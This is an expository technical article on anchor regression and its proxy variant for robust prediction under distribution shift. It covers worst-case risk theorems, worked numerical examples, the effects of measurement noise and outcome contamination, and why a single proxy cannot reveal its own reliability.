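# Robust prediction when the variables behind a distribution shift are unobserved or measured only by noisy proxies

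## Distribution shift, unrecorded causes and anchor regression

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a predictive model and the data to which people later apply it. It often comes from a background factor that affects both the inputs and the outcome. For example, a model might predict a patient's long-term health from present health, both of which are affected by access to healthcare, income and smoking. These factors are distributed differently in another region, so the relation between present and later health differs there too. Season can similarly change the relation between inputs and outcome in a model of air pollution. A statistician could check how the prediction errors vary with the background factor if it were recorded, but often it isn't. Oberst, Thams and colleagues (2021), in *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance*, start from the case of a socioeconomic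 variable that is missing from the training data and whose distribution varies by place and over time.

The causes of a shift usually go unrecorded when AI systems are trained. Developers tune language models on preference data, in which people label the better of two responses. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out that a user's expertise and aims shape both the prompts and the labels but are not directly observable. The datasets contain prompts, responses and labels, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, note that they usually lack the rater's workload and earlier exposure, and often a reliable rater identity. After release, the prompts also change with time, place and user group, a shift that *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) aims to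 measure.

Anchor regression is a linear prediction method that limits the prediction error such shifts can cause, up to a shift strength chosen in advance. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Anchor regression* for the case where the training data include the background factor. This section covers that case first because every weaker guarantee is a modification of the one that holds there.

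### The linear model and interventions on A

Write X for the predictors, Y for the target, H for any other hidden variables and A for the background factor. A is the anchor variable: it has no causes inside the system, and its change between training and deployment produces the shift. It may have several components. The model is a linear structural causal model, meaning a set of equations in which each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus noise:

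(X, Y, H) = B (X, Y, H) + M A + ε

The matrix B holds the effects of X, Y and H on one another, and M holds the direct effects of A on all three. The noise ε is independent of A, and both have mean zero and finite variance, but neither has to be Gaussian. The matrices E[AA'] and I − B must be invertible, where I is the identity matrix. When the causal graph has no loops, I − B is always invertible.

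Rothenhäusler and colleagues count 512 different causal graphs that fit the model when there is one variable of each kind. A may act directly on Y or on H. Instrumental variables regression, the older technique from economics, allows neither effect because it assumes that an instrument influences Y only through X.

Solving the equations gives

(X, Y, H) = (I − B)⁻¹ (M A + ε)

so each variable is a fixed linear function of A and the noise. An intervention, written do(A := v), replaces A by some other quantity v and leaves B, M and the distribution of ε as they were. The new v can be a constant or a random variable, provided it is independent of ε. Deployment in a new hospital or a new season then amounts to do(A := v) for a v that nobody knows beforehand.

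A linear predictor with coefficients b predicts b'X, and its residual is R(b) = Y − b'X. Since X and Y are both linear in A and ε, the residual is too:

R(b) = s(b)'A + n(b)

Here n(b) is a weighted sum of the noise terms, with mean zero and independent of A. The vector s(b) is the residual slope, which is how much the residual changes when A changes by one unit. After an intervention the residual becomes s(b)'v + n(b), with the same slope and noise, and nearly all of what follows depends on this property.

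Ordinary least squares chooses b to minimise E[R(b)²] on the training distribution. The robust alternative is to fix a set of possible interventions and choose the b that minimises the worst-case risk, which is the largest expected squared error over that set. The choice of set matters because, if v may be arbitrarily large in every direction, only predictors with slope s(b) = 0 can have finite worst-case risk.

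### The anchor regression objective and its guarantee

Anchor regression minimises

E[R(b)²] + λ E[(E[R(b) | A])²]

The inner expectation E[R(b) | A] is the part of the error that can be predicted from A. If A is a hospital label, it is the average residual in each hospital. The penalty weight λ (lambda) sets how much extra weight this part gets beyond its share in the ordinary squared error. Rothenhäusler and colleagues write the same objective with a parameter γ that equals 1 + λ. Computing the penalty requires values of A in the training data but not at deployment, because the predictor uses only X. Where A is missing, a proxy, meaning a noisy measurement of it, can replace it, but less effectively.

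Their main theorem is an equality. For every b, and every λ of at least −1, the objective equals the largest expected squared error over all interventions with

E[vv'] ≤ (1 + λ) E[AA']

For matrices, this inequality means that in every direction, the second moment of v is at most 1 + λ times the second moment of A in training. With a single A of variance 1, it reduces to E[v²] ≤ 1 + λ. The second moment depends on both the mean and the spread of v. For example, it is 6 for a v with mean 2 and variance 2, and also for a v that always equals √6 (about 2.45).

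The proof takes only a few lines. Under do(A := v), the expected squared error is

E[(s(b)'v + n(b))²] = s(b)'E[vv']s(b) + E[n(b)²]

The cross term drops out because n(b) has mean zero and is independent of v. By the restriction on v, the right-hand side is at most

(1 + λ) s(b)'E[AA']s(b) + E[n(b)²]

and some v reaches this bound, for instance a fresh copy of A multiplied by the square root of 1 + λ. A suitable constant v reaches it as well, so the worst case need not involve any randomness in A.

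In the training objective, the penalty equals λ s(b)'E[AA']s(b), because E[R(b) | A] = s(b)'A. The ordinary squared error is s(b)'E[AA']s(b) + E[n(b)²]. The sum of the two equals the bound, which completes the proof.

Because the equality holds for every b, the value of the objective is the worst-case risk, and the same b minimises both. Training data therefore suffice to compute the worst-case error under shifts that never occurred in training. Least squares is the case λ = 0, so it is optimal against shifts no larger, in second moment, than the variation in the training data. At λ = −1 the robustness set contains only v = 0, and the method amounts to removing the influence of A from X and Y before the regression. As λ tends to infinity, the solution approaches that of two-stage least squares, the standard estimator in instrumental variables regression, whenever the two-stage solution is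 unique.

The theorem does not require A and the noise to be independent. *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* (Londschien, 2026) proves it assuming only that they are uncorrelated, which allows some hospitals to have noisier data than others. The guarantee then applies to the shifted distribution with average noise, and does not bound the error in a particular hospital whose noise is above average.

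### A running example

One small example, from the supplement to Oberst and colleagues' paper, will serve for the later sections too. Let A have variance 1, and let

X = A + noise, Y = A + noise

where the two noise terms are independent, each with variance 1. The residual is

R(b) = (1 − b) A + (noise of Y) − b (noise of X)

so the residual slope is s(b) = 1 − b. Let m be the second moment of A at test. The expected squared error is then

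(1 − b)² m + b² + 1

Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives −2(1 − b)m + 2b = 0, so b = m/(m + 1). Moving b towards 1 reduces the effect of A but increases the effect of the noise in X.

In training, m is 1 and least squares gives b = 0.5. Anchor regression with λ = 5 minimizes the worst-case error for m up to 6 and gives b = 6/7, or about 0.86. As λ grows, b approaches 1, where the error no longer depends on A. An intercept would not reduce the worst-case error, because for every v the robustness set also contains −v.

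(Readers who check the source should know of a misprint. Equation 20 of the supplement has the variance of Y's noise in the denominator of the best coefficient. Differentiating the error in the preceding equation gives the variance of X's noise, and the later worst-case formula has it right. With both variances equal to 1 the numbers come out the same. In that formula λ also stands for the bound on the second moment itself, which is 1 + λ in the notation used here.)

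The expected squared error of four coefficients, for four values of m, is as follows.

| Coefficient b | m = 0 | m = 1 (as in training) | m = 6 | m = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (causal) | 1.00 | 2.00 | 7.00 | 21.00 |
| 0.5 (least squares) | 1.25 | 1.50 | 2.75 | 6.25 |
| 6/7 (λ = 5) | 1.73 | 1.76 | 1.86 | 2.14 |
| 1 (invariant) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

### Causal and invariant coefficients

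In this example, A causes both X and Y, but X does not cause Y, so changing X by hand would not change Y. The causal coefficient is therefore 0, while the invariant coefficient, which makes the error independent of A, is 1. The causal coefficient is the least stable of the four in the table, although people often equate it with the invariant coefficient on the reasoning that causal relations are the stable ones.

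A slightly more general model, also from Oberst and colleagues, shows where the difference comes from. Let X = β_X A + noise and Y = α X + β_Y A + noise, so that α is the causal effect of X on Y. The residual slope is (α − b)β_X + β_Y, which is zero at

b = α + β_Y/β_X

With the extra term β_Y/β_X, the coefficient on X reflects both X's own effect on Y and its use as a proxy for A. If A has no direct effect on Y, as in the instrumental variables setting, then β_Y is 0 and the two coefficients are equal. The causal coefficient α is also the best predictor when deployment fixes A at zero, because A then contributes nothing to Y.

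The safest coefficient depends on which variable shifts. Suppose that in the running example someone sets X directly, say with a drug that alters the measured value and nothing else. X then carries no information about Y, and the best coefficient is 0. With the invariant coefficient of 1, every change in X would cause an equally large error in the prediction. This fits Rothenhäusler and colleagues' description of the causal solution as the best predictor under arbitrarily strong interventions on X. In another of their examples, a hidden confounder shifts instead, and the true causal coefficient has a larger error than both least squares and anchor regression at every strength of shift they plotted.

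When A acts directly on Y, the data in general do not determine the causal coefficient. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, argues that it is still worth searching for residuals uncorrelated with A, and speaks of a "diluted form of causality". A variable is diluted causal for Y if its coefficient stays nonzero as λ grows without limit. Such a variable helps to predict Y in a stable way as A varies, but it need not be a cause of Y. In the running example, X is diluted causal for Y although it has no effect on Y.

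An invariant coefficient may also not exist. The condition s(b) = 0 gives one equation for each component of A, so if A has more components than there are predictors, there may be no solution. In that case, the anchor objective is still well defined and keeps its worst-case guarantee for bounded shifts.

### Why full invariance can be a bad aim

In the table, the invariant coefficient has a constant error of 2.00, which is a third more than the 1.50 of least squares under training conditions. Its error is lower than that of least squares only when m exceeds 3, and lower than that of the λ = 5 solution only when m exceeds 13. A user who expects the variance of A to double at most would do better with least squares than with either of the more cautious predictors.

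The same thing happens when the invariant coefficient is the causal one. Rothenhäusler and colleagues consider X = A + H + noise and Y = X + 2H + noise, where A is 1 or −1 with equal probability and H and both noise terms have variance 1. The causal coefficient is 1, and least squares gives about 1.67. If A is replaced by a constant t in deployment, the causal coefficient has an expected squared error of 5 for every t. Their equations imply that the least squares error is about 3.2 at t = 0 and rises to 5 at t = 2, twice the size of the shifts in training. Anchor regression with λ = 4 gives a coefficient of about 1.29, and its error is about 4.0 at t = 0 and stays below 5 until t is about 3.5.

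Székely, Sippel and colleagues (2022), in *Robust detection and attribution of climate change under interventions*, predicted the warming influence of carbon dioxide from maps of simulated temperature, with the strength of the sun as the anchor variable. Solar strength varied by up to 6 watts per square metre in the training simulations and by 25 in the test simulations. The researchers compared least squares with anchor regression at λ = 99, adding to both a ridge penalty, which holds coefficients small to prevent overfitting. With the sun in its normal state, the typical error (root mean squared) was 0.33 watts per square metre for least squares and 0.42 for anchor regression, which is about a quarter higher. Under the strong solar changes, the error was 1.32 for least squares and 0.62 for anchor regression, which is about half as large. In a simulation of Bühlmann's, anchor regression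 was likewise clearly better than least squares when the test data amplified the variation in A, and slightly worse when they did not.

So λ should match the shift one expects, which one cannot learn from the training data. Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in the largest application so far, *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*. They used nine intensive-care databases covering 400,000 patients, with the identity of the database as the anchor. For some of the databases held out of training, the squared error in predicting creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, fell by about 1 to 3%. In several cases, though, a model trained only on local patients would have needed around twice as many of them to match the improved predictor as to match the unpenalised one. To choose λ, they left out one training database at a time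 and found the value that predicted it best. This typically gave a λ between 0 and 3, which they consider reasonable for ordinary adult units but too small for the most unusual targets, such as a children's hospital. The training hospitals resembled one another, so the procedure tested only mild shifts.

The hospital data also did not fit the linear model, in which all differences in error between hospitals come from the size of the shift. The observed differences were far larger than the penalty could account for. The gains are evidence that the method can help when its assumptions fail, but the exact equality between objective and worst-case error does not hold here.

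Raising λ as a precaution has another drawback when A has several components, because λ scales the robustness set in every direction at once. Londschien gives an example with two components. In nine tenths of the environments, A shifts by 1 along the first axis, and in the remaining tenth it shifts by 3 along the second. Anchor regression needs λ of at least 9 to cover the rare shifts. The robustness set then also includes shifts of size 3 along the first axis, where none larger than 1 occurred, and this reduces accuracy in the common environments. Londschien proposes replacing the average in the penalty with an average over the worst fraction of environments. With that fraction set to a tenth, the method covers the rare shifts without raising λ above zero.

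## One noisy proxy and the weaker guarantee it gives

A health study may lack reliable data on household income but have the income that patients reported on a questionnaire. Oberst and colleagues showed that when such a measurement replaces A, anchor regression still protects against shifts in A, but over a smaller range. How much smaller depends on the noise in the measurement.

### Proxy anchor regression

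Let the proxy W consist of one or more recorded variables with

W = ΓA + u

The loading matrix Γ holds the effect of each component of A on each proxy, and u is measurement noise with mean zero. The measurement noise must be uncorrelated with A and with ε, the noise in X, Y and H. The measurement errors in different components of W may be correlated, and the method can be run without knowing Γ or the variance of u.

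Proxy anchor regression minimises

E[R(b)²] + λ E[R(b)W'] E[WW']⁻¹ E[W R(b)]

The expression after λ is the mean square of the best linear prediction of the residual from W. It is zero when a linear regression of the residual on W has zero coefficients. The original penalty uses E[R(b) | A], which is linear in A under the model, but E[R(b) | W] need not be linear in W. For instance, if A is 1 or −1 and u is Gaussian, the conditional expectation of A given W is an S-shaped function of W. The definition therefore uses linear prediction, which depends only on covariances.

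Anchor regression is easy to compute because, as Rothenhäusler and colleagues point out, it amounts to least squares on transformed data. The same holds with W in place of A. One regresses X and Y on W, multiplies the fitted values by √(1 + λ) − 1, adds them to the original data, and runs ordinary least squares on the result. Like A, W is needed only in training.

W has no effect on anything else in the model. If patients filled in the questionnaire differently, neither their health nor their other measurements would change. Treating W as the anchor variable would only give a guarantee about changes in W, and a useful guarantee has to be about A, so it needs a separate theorem.

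### The theorem and its proof

For every b, and every λ of at least −1, the objective equals the largest expected squared error over all interventions do(A := v) with

E[vv'] ≤ E[AA'] + λΩ, where Ω = E[AW'] E[WW']⁻¹ E[WA']

When A is recorded, the bound is E[AA'] + λE[AA'], so the only change is that Ω replaces the second E[AA'].

The proof starts from the residual R(b) = s(b)'A + n(b). Multiplying it by W and taking expectations gives

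E[W R(b)] = E[WA'] s(b) + E[W n(b)]

The last term is zero, because n(b) is a weighted sum of the components of ε, and W is uncorrelated with all of them. Substituting what remains into the penalty gives

E[R(b)W'] E[WW']⁻¹ E[W R(b)] = s(b)'Ω s(b)

The ordinary squared error is s(b)'E[AA']s(b) + E[n(b)²], as in the case where A is recorded. The whole objective is therefore

s(b)'(E[AA'] + λΩ)s(b) + E[n(b)²]

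After an intervention, the expected squared error is s(b)'E[vv']s(b) + E[n(b)²]. Under the restriction on v, this error is at most the objective, and it equals the objective for a random v whose second moment equals the bound, which completes the proof.

Ω also has a simple interpretation. Split A into the part that a linear regression on W can predict and the remainder. Ω is the second moment of the predictable part, and E[AA'] − Ω is the second moment of the remainder. The penalty multiplies the first by 1 + λ and leaves the second at its training level:

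(1 + λ)Ω + (E[AA'] − Ω) = E[AA'] + λΩ

The same bound follows from Londschien's version of the original theorem, which requires only that the noise be uncorrelated with the anchor. Here the predictable part of A serves as the anchor, and the rest of A counts as noise.

The second moment of the remainder is positive semidefinite, so Ω lies between zero and E[AA']. For positive λ, the robustness set therefore contains the least squares set, E[vv'] ≤ E[AA'], and lies inside the set that the same λ would give if A were recorded. Less measurement noise makes W a better predictor of A, so Ω and the robustness set grow. If W has no noise and Γ is invertible, Ω equals E[AA'] and the full guarantee holds.

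At λ = −1, the robustness set contains only v = 0 if A is recorded. With a proxy, the set still contains shifts up to E[AA'] − Ω, because adjusting for a noisy measurement removes only part of A's influence.

### One anchor variable and the reliability ratio

If A and W each have a single component, Ω is ρ times the variance of A. The number ρ (rho) is the reliability ratio, which is the share of W's variance that comes from A and not from measurement noise. It is also the squared correlation between A and W, so it does not depend on the units of W. For an A of variance 1, the robustness set is

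E[v²] ≤ 1 + λρ

In the running example, where X = A + noise and Y = A + noise, suppose we observe only W = A + u instead of A, and u has variance 1.5. W then has variance 2.5, so ρ is 1/2.5 = 0.4. At λ = 5, the method covers second moments m of A up to 1 + 5 × 0.4 = 3, while anchor regression with A recorded would cover m up to 6. The best coefficient for a bound of m is m/(m + 1), so b is 0.75 with W, compared with 6/7 (about 0.86) with A.

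The general formula for one predictor and one proxy gives the same value. Writing κ for λ/E[W²], it is

b = (E[XY] + κE[WX]E[WY]) / (E[X²] + κE[WX]²)

Here κ is 5/2.5 = 2, and b is (1 + 2)/(2 + 2). (The closed form in Oberst and colleagues' supplement omits a factor E[WX]. This makes no difference in the example, where E[WX] is 1, but it does in general.)

If the second moment of A rises to 6 at deployment, the expected squared error is 2.75 for least squares, 1.94 for the proxy method and 1.86 for anchor regression with A recorded. So a proxy in which 60% of the variance is noise still provides about nine tenths of the improvement over least squares that A itself provides. If no shift occurs, the proxy method's weaker penalty gives it a lower error than anchor regression with A, 1.63 compared with 1.76. At m = 20, far outside both robustness sets, the error is 2.81 for the proxy method and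 2.14 for anchor regression with A.

How these numbers change with the noise, at λ = 5 throughout, is as follows.

| Noise variance of W | ρ | Largest m covered | b | Minimum of the objective | Error at m = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 6.00 | 0.86 | 1.86 | 1.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 4.33 | 0.81 | 1.81 | 1.87 |
| 1.5 | 0.40 | 3.00 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 1.94 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 2.00 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 2.11 |
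| 9 | 0.10 | 1.50 | 0.60 | 1.60 | 2.32 |
| No limit (least squares) | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 2.75 |

In the last two columns, the minimum of the objective falls as the proxy gets worse, while the error under the shift that the user meant to cover rises. A user who overlooked the noise would take the 1.75 in the third row as the worst-case error for m up to 6, but it is the worst case only for m up to 3.

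Oberst and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation. As the proxy became noisier, the single-proxy method's performance moved from that of anchor regression with A recorded towards that of least squares. This follows from the theorem, so the simulation illustrates the theorem but is not evidence that real proxies meet the theorem's conditions.

The weaker guarantee can also be expressed as how often the error bound fails. Rothenhäusler and colleagues show that for Gaussian data, anchor regression minimises a quantile of the expected squared error across values of A. In the running example with Gaussian variables and λ = 5, the bound fails for about 1 in 70 values of A drawn from the training distribution when A is recorded, and for about 1 in 12 when only the proxy is available.

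In practice, ρ varies by field. *One Instrument to Rule Them All* (2021), a paper on instrumental variables in economics, treats 0.65 as a reasonably conservative reliability for the kind of data it considers. In the running example, that reliability would give a bound of 4.25 at λ = 5 and an error of 1.87 at m = 6, about 1% above the error with A recorded. A rough annotation or a variable collected for another purpose may be less reliable.

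With a single anchor variable, a proxy with weight λ gives the same predictor as A with weight λρ. If ρ were known, the user could correct for the noise by dividing the intended weight by ρ. In the example, λ = 5/0.4 = 12.5 restores the bound to 6 and b to 6/7. But with one proxy, the data do not determine ρ, so the user knows only that the predictor is optimal for some bound between 1 and 1 + λ.

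### Several anchor variables and a distorted set

With more than one component of A, dividing λ by a number is usually not enough, even if all the reliabilities are known. Suppose that A has two uncorrelated components of variance 1, such as income and air quality, and a separate proxy measures each of them. Let the reliabilities be 0.9 and 0.1, and let the measurement errors be uncorrelated. Ω is then a diagonal matrix with entries 0.9 and 0.1, and the bounds on the two second moments are

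1 + 0.9λ and 1 + 0.1λ

If A were recorded, λ = 5 would allow second moments up to 6 in every direction, so the constant shifts in the robustness set would form a disc of radius 2.45. With the proxies, the same λ gives bounds of 5.5 along the first axis and 1.5 along the second, so the disc becomes an ellipse with semi-axes of 2.35 and 1.22. Raising the bound to 6 along the second axis, which is weakly measured, takes λ = 50, but that raises the bound along the first to 46. The two bounds are equal only at λ = 0, which is least squares, so no positive λ makes the set a disc.

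The effect on prediction error can be seen by extending the running example to two components, A₁ and A₂, with X₁ = A₁ + noise, X₂ = A₂ + noise and Y = A₁ + A₂ + noise, where all noise variances equal 1. Each coefficient then depends on only one of the two bounds. A shift raises the second moment of one component from 1 to 6 and leaves the other at 1. The expected squared errors are as follows.

| Predictor | b₁, b₂ | No shift | Shift in A₁ | Shift in A₂ |
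|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.50, 0.50 | 2.00 | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| A recorded, λ = 5 | 0.86, 0.86 | 2.51 | 2.61 | 2.61 |
| Proxies, λ = 5 | 0.85, 0.60 | 2.26 | 2.38 | 3.06 |
| Proxies, λ = 50 | 0.98, 0.86 | 2.71 | 2.72 | 2.82 |

At λ = 5, the proxies protect well against a shift in A₁ but hardly at all against one in A₂, where the error is close to that of least squares. Raising λ to 50 fixes this, but the error when nothing shifts is then 2.71, about a third higher than that of least squares. Much of the extra protection is against shifts in A₁ that nobody expects.

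When the anchors are recorded, the robustness set has the same shape as the variation in the training data, but with proxies its shape also depends on the quality of the measurements. A factor that varies a lot in training gets little extra protection if its proxy is poor, however much the factor matters for the prediction.

Weighting the two proxies separately, by 5/0.9 (about 5.6) and 50, would restore the disc in this example, but choosing those weights requires knowing the two reliabilities. With a second proxy for each component, we can correct for the noise without knowing the reliabilities. If no proxy contains any signal from some direction of A, the bound in that direction stays at its training level for every λ.

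### What measurement noise leaves intact

The noise makes no difference, however, to the condition for a zero penalty. The penalty on W is zero when E[W R(b)] = 0, which by the first step of the proof means

E[WA'] s(b) = 0

The noise u does not appear in this equation because it is uncorrelated with A. If E[WA'] has full column rank, the only solution is s(b) = 0, which is also the condition for a zero penalty with A itself. Full column rank means that every direction of A is correlated with at least one proxy, which requires at least as many proxies as components of A.

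If an invariant coefficient exists, both methods therefore converge, as λ tends to infinity, to the invariant coefficient with the least remaining noise E[n(b)²]. In the running example, this is b = 1, however noisy W is. A user who wants protection against arbitrarily large shifts in A, and accepts the drawbacks of full invariance, can get it even with a very noisy proxy.

Economists know a similar result for instrumental variables. Jiang and Ding (2019), in *Measurement errors in the binary instrumental variable model*, study experiments in which people do not always take the treatment they are assigned. The usual estimate divides the effect of assignment on the outcome by its effect on taking the treatment. If assignment raises uptake by 40 percentage points and recovery by 8, the estimate is 0.2. If the records of who was assigned are partly wrong, in a way unrelated to anything else,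 both measured effects shrink by the same factor, say to 20 and 4 points, and the ratio is still 0.2. Errors in recording the treatment or the outcome do bias the estimate, because they change only one of the two measured effects.

The noise makes the estimate less precise. In the running example, the limiting coefficient is the covariance of W and Y divided by the covariance of W and X. In a large sample, the variance of its estimate is 1/ρ times what it would be with A, so a reliability of 0.4 requires 2.5 times as many observations for the same precision. More data removes this imprecision but does not restore the bound of 6 at λ = 5.

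The rank condition fails when there are too few proxies. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) gives an example with two environments, in which the shifts are unobserved and the only available anchor is an environment label. The label imposes a single condition, that the mean residual be equal in both environments. One equation does not generally determine several coefficients, and in this example anchor regression does not reach the causal solution even as λ grows without limit.

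The limits can also differ when the rank condition holds but no invariant coefficient exists. Suppose there is only one predictor, and the residual slopes for two components of A are 1 − b and 2 − b. No b makes both zero. With A recorded and both variances equal to 1, the limit minimises (1 − b)² + (2 − b)², which gives b = 1.5. With proxies of reliability 0.9 and 0.1, it minimises 0.9(1 − b)² + 0.1(2 − b)², which gives b = 1.1. The poorly measured component loses most of its influence, and increasing λ does not restore it.

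### Proxies contaminated by the outcome

The proof depends on W being uncorrelated with the noise in X and Y. Ordinary measurement error, however large, does not violate this assumption, but even a small influence of the outcome on the proxy does. Suppose that in the running example

W = A + u + 0.2 × (noise of Y)

The covariance of W with the residual is now

E[W R(b)] = (1 − b) + 0.2

which is zero at b = 1.2. As λ grows, the coefficient therefore tends to 1.2 and not to the invariant value of 1. At 1.2 the residual slope is −0.2, and the expected squared error is 2.44 + 0.04m. This exceeds the constant error of 2.00 at b = 1 for every m, and it grows without limit as m does. The objective also no longer equals the worst-case error over a set of shifts in A, because part of the penalty now comes from the noise in Y.

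This problem cannot be detected from the training data. At b = 1.2 the residual is uncorrelated with W, so the predictor would appear invariant when checked against the proxy. Reducing u would not help, because the limit is 1.2 whatever the variance of u. Collecting more data would not help either, because it would only make the estimate of the wrong coefficient more precise.

The damage depends on λ and on the sign of the contamination. With u of variance 1.5, λ = 5 gives b = 0.85, which is closer to the intended 0.86 than a clean proxy's 0.75, because the contamination raises the coefficient by nearly as much as the measurement noise lowers it. Once λ exceeds about 12.7, b is above 1. If the share of Y's noise is −0.2 instead, both effects lower the coefficient. At λ = 5, b is then 0.65 and the error at m = 6 is 2.16, compared with 1.94 for the clean proxy. As λ grows, b approaches 0.8.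 Contamination by the noise in X has a similar effect, and with a share of 0.2 the limit is 1/1.2, or about 0.83.

Whether the assumption is reasonable often depends on when and how the proxy was recorded. Jiang and Ding leave out instrument errors that depend on other variables because the instrument is often measured before the treatment and the outcome, which makes its error unlikely to depend on them. This is plausible for a list of treatment assignments, but many proxies for an unrecorded background factor are recorded later. In the health study, patients whose health worsened for reasons unrelated to their circumstances may have lost work before they filled in the questionnaire. Their reported income would then contain part of the noise in the outcome, with a positive sign as in the example above. Income reported at the start of the study would avoid this problem, even if the answers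 were less accurate.

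## Why one proxy cannot reveal its own reliability

With a single anchor variable, dividing λ by the reliability ratio ρ would correct for the measurement noise, but ρ cannot be estimated from the training data. If W correlates only weakly with X and Y, it may be a noisy measurement of A, or a precise measurement of an A that has little effect on them. The first case requires a much larger correction than the second, but both can produce exactly the same data.

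### Seven parameters and six moments

Vollmer, Pfister and Weichwald (2026), in *Identifying Causal Effects Using a Single Proxy Variable*, define identification by comparing models. A quantity is identified if it has the same value in every model that agrees with what is known about the data. To show that ρ is not identified, it is enough to find two models with different ρ that produce the same distribution of X, Y and W. Oberst and colleagues construct a whole family of them by adding a proxy to their earlier model in which X may affect Y:

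W = ΓA + u, X = β_X A + noise, Y = αX + β_Y A + noise

where A has variance 1 and all the noise terms are Gaussian and independent. The model has seven unknown parameters: Γ, β_X, β_Y, α and the three noise variances. With Gaussian noise, as *Causal Effect Identification in lvLiNGAM from Higher-Order Cumulants* (2025) notes, the covariance matrix contains all the information in the data. For three variables with mean zero, that is six numbers.

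Having fewer equations than unknowns does not prove that ρ in particular is undetermined, but two of the equations show why it is:

cov(W, X) = Γβ_X and cov(W, Y) = Γ(β_Y + αβ_X)

If we halve Γ and double the effect of A on both X and Y, neither covariance changes. We can then adjust the noise variances and α to keep the other four moments the same too. The new model has a noisier proxy and a more influential A.

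In Oberst and colleagues' numerical example, X, Y and W all have variance 9, cov(X, Y) is 3, cov(W, X) is 1 and cov(W, Y) is 2. At λ = 5, proxy anchor regression gives

b = (3 + (5/9) × 1 × 2) / (9 + (5/9) × 1²) = 37/86

or about 0.43, whatever ρ is. The coefficient that minimises the worst-case error over the intended set, E[v²] ≤ 1 + λ, does depend on ρ. Replacing λ by λ/ρ in the same formula gives

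b = (27ρ + 2λ) / (81ρ + λ)

Four of the models that fit these moments are as follows.

| ρ | Noise variance of W | β_X | β_Y | α | Correct b at λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 4.50 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| 0.1 | 8.10 | 1.05 | 2.00 | 0.10 | 0.97 |
| 0.06 | 8.46 | 1.36 | 2.86 | −0.10 | 1.18 |

All four rows fit the data equally well. A larger sample would give more precise estimates of the six moments, but it would not show which row is correct. The proxy method's 0.43 is correct only if W has no noise, and at ρ = 0.06 the correct coefficient is nearly three times as large. Only the invariant coefficient, cov(W, Y)/cov(W, X) = 2, is the same in every row.

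Even the sign of α, the causal effect of X on Y, is undetermined. *A Cross-Moment Approach for Causal Effect Estimation* (Kivva, Salehkaleybar and Kiyavash, 2023) proves in general that no method can uniquely determine the causal effect if the treatment, the outcome and the single proxy are jointly Gaussian. Causal knowledge from elsewhere could determine ρ. If a user knew that X has no effect on Y, α would be 0, leaving six unknowns for six moments, and ρ would have to be 2/27, or about 0.07.

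### A lower bound on ρ

The data do rule out some values of ρ. Oberst and colleagues point out that ρ cannot be smaller than the squared correlation of W and X, which is 1/81 (about 0.012) in the example. The noise variance of Y must also be nonnegative, and they find numerically that this restricts ρ to between 0.06 and 1. They do not give an exact limit, but one can be derived from the model.

Suppose we regress W on X and Y together. The measurement noise u is uncorrelated with both, so X and Y can predict W only by predicting A. The share of W's variance that they explain is therefore

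R²(W) = ρ × R²(A)

where R²(A) is the share of A's variance that they would explain if someone had recorded A. That share is at most 1, so

ρ ≥ R²(W)

In the example, the variance explained is (1, 2) Σ⁻¹ (1, 2)' = 33/72, where Σ is the covariance matrix of X and Y. Dividing by the variance of W gives a lower bound of 33/648, or about 0.051. No analysis of the same moments can improve on this bound, because the equations have a solution with nonnegative noise variances for every ρ between the bound and 1. At the bound, the noise variance of Y is zero.

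The bound's usefulness depends on how well X and Y together predict A. In the running example, where X and Y are both A plus noise of variance 1, they would explain two thirds of A's variance. If the true ρ is 0.4, the bound is 0.27. A user who took 0.27 as the true ρ would raise λ from 5 to 18.75 and get b = 0.89. At m = 6, the error would be 1.87, compared with 1.94 without correction and 1.86 with A recorded. This correction is too large, and it raises the error under training conditions from 1.63 to 1.81.

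In a small sample, R² tends to come out too high, so a lower confidence limit is safer than the estimate. The bound can also fail if W contains part of the noise in Y. X and Y can then predict W without predicting A, so R²(W) may exceed ρ.

### Sensitivity analysis over the admissible range

A user who cannot find out ρ can still calculate how much it matters. For a model with reliability ρ, the worst-case error of a coefficient b over the intended set is

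E[R(b)²] + (λ/ρ) × (E[W R(b)])² / E[W²]

Everything here except ρ can be estimated from training data. In Oberst and colleagues' example the expression becomes

9 − 6b + 9b² + 5(2 − b)²/(9ρ)

The table evaluates it for three coefficients, and the last column gives the lowest value that any b can achieve.

| ρ | b = 0.43 (no correction) | b = 0.91 (compromise) | b = 1.25 (most cautious) | Best possible |
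|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.45 | 11.68 | 15.82 | 9.45 |
| 0.5 | 10.82 | 12.33 | 16.14 | 10.75 |
| 0.1 | 21.77 | 17.59 | 18.66 | 17.54 |
| 0.06 | 30.90 | 21.97 | 20.76 | 20.68 |
| 0.051 | 34.97 | 23.92 | 21.70 | 21.70 |

For every b other than the invariant one, the worst-case error rises as ρ falls. A guarantee that holds for all admissible ρ must therefore be based on the lowest value, which is equivalent to proxy anchor regression with weight λ/R²(W). Here this gives b = 1.25 and a guaranteed error of 21.70. Without any shift, this predictor has an error of 15.51, compared with 8.00 for least squares and 9.00 for always predicting zero. Few users would accept such a predictor just because W might be almost entirely noise.

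The coefficient in the middle column, b = 0.91, minimises the largest gap between the worst-case error and the lowest that a user who knew ρ could achieve. That largest gap is 2.22, compared with 6.37 for the most cautious coefficient and 13.27 for the uncorrected one.

If outside knowledge makes the user confident that ρ is at least 0.5, the correct coefficient lies between 0.43 and 0.52, and the uncorrected predictor's worst case is within 1% of the best possible. Most of the difficulty in this example comes from reliabilities below about 0.2.

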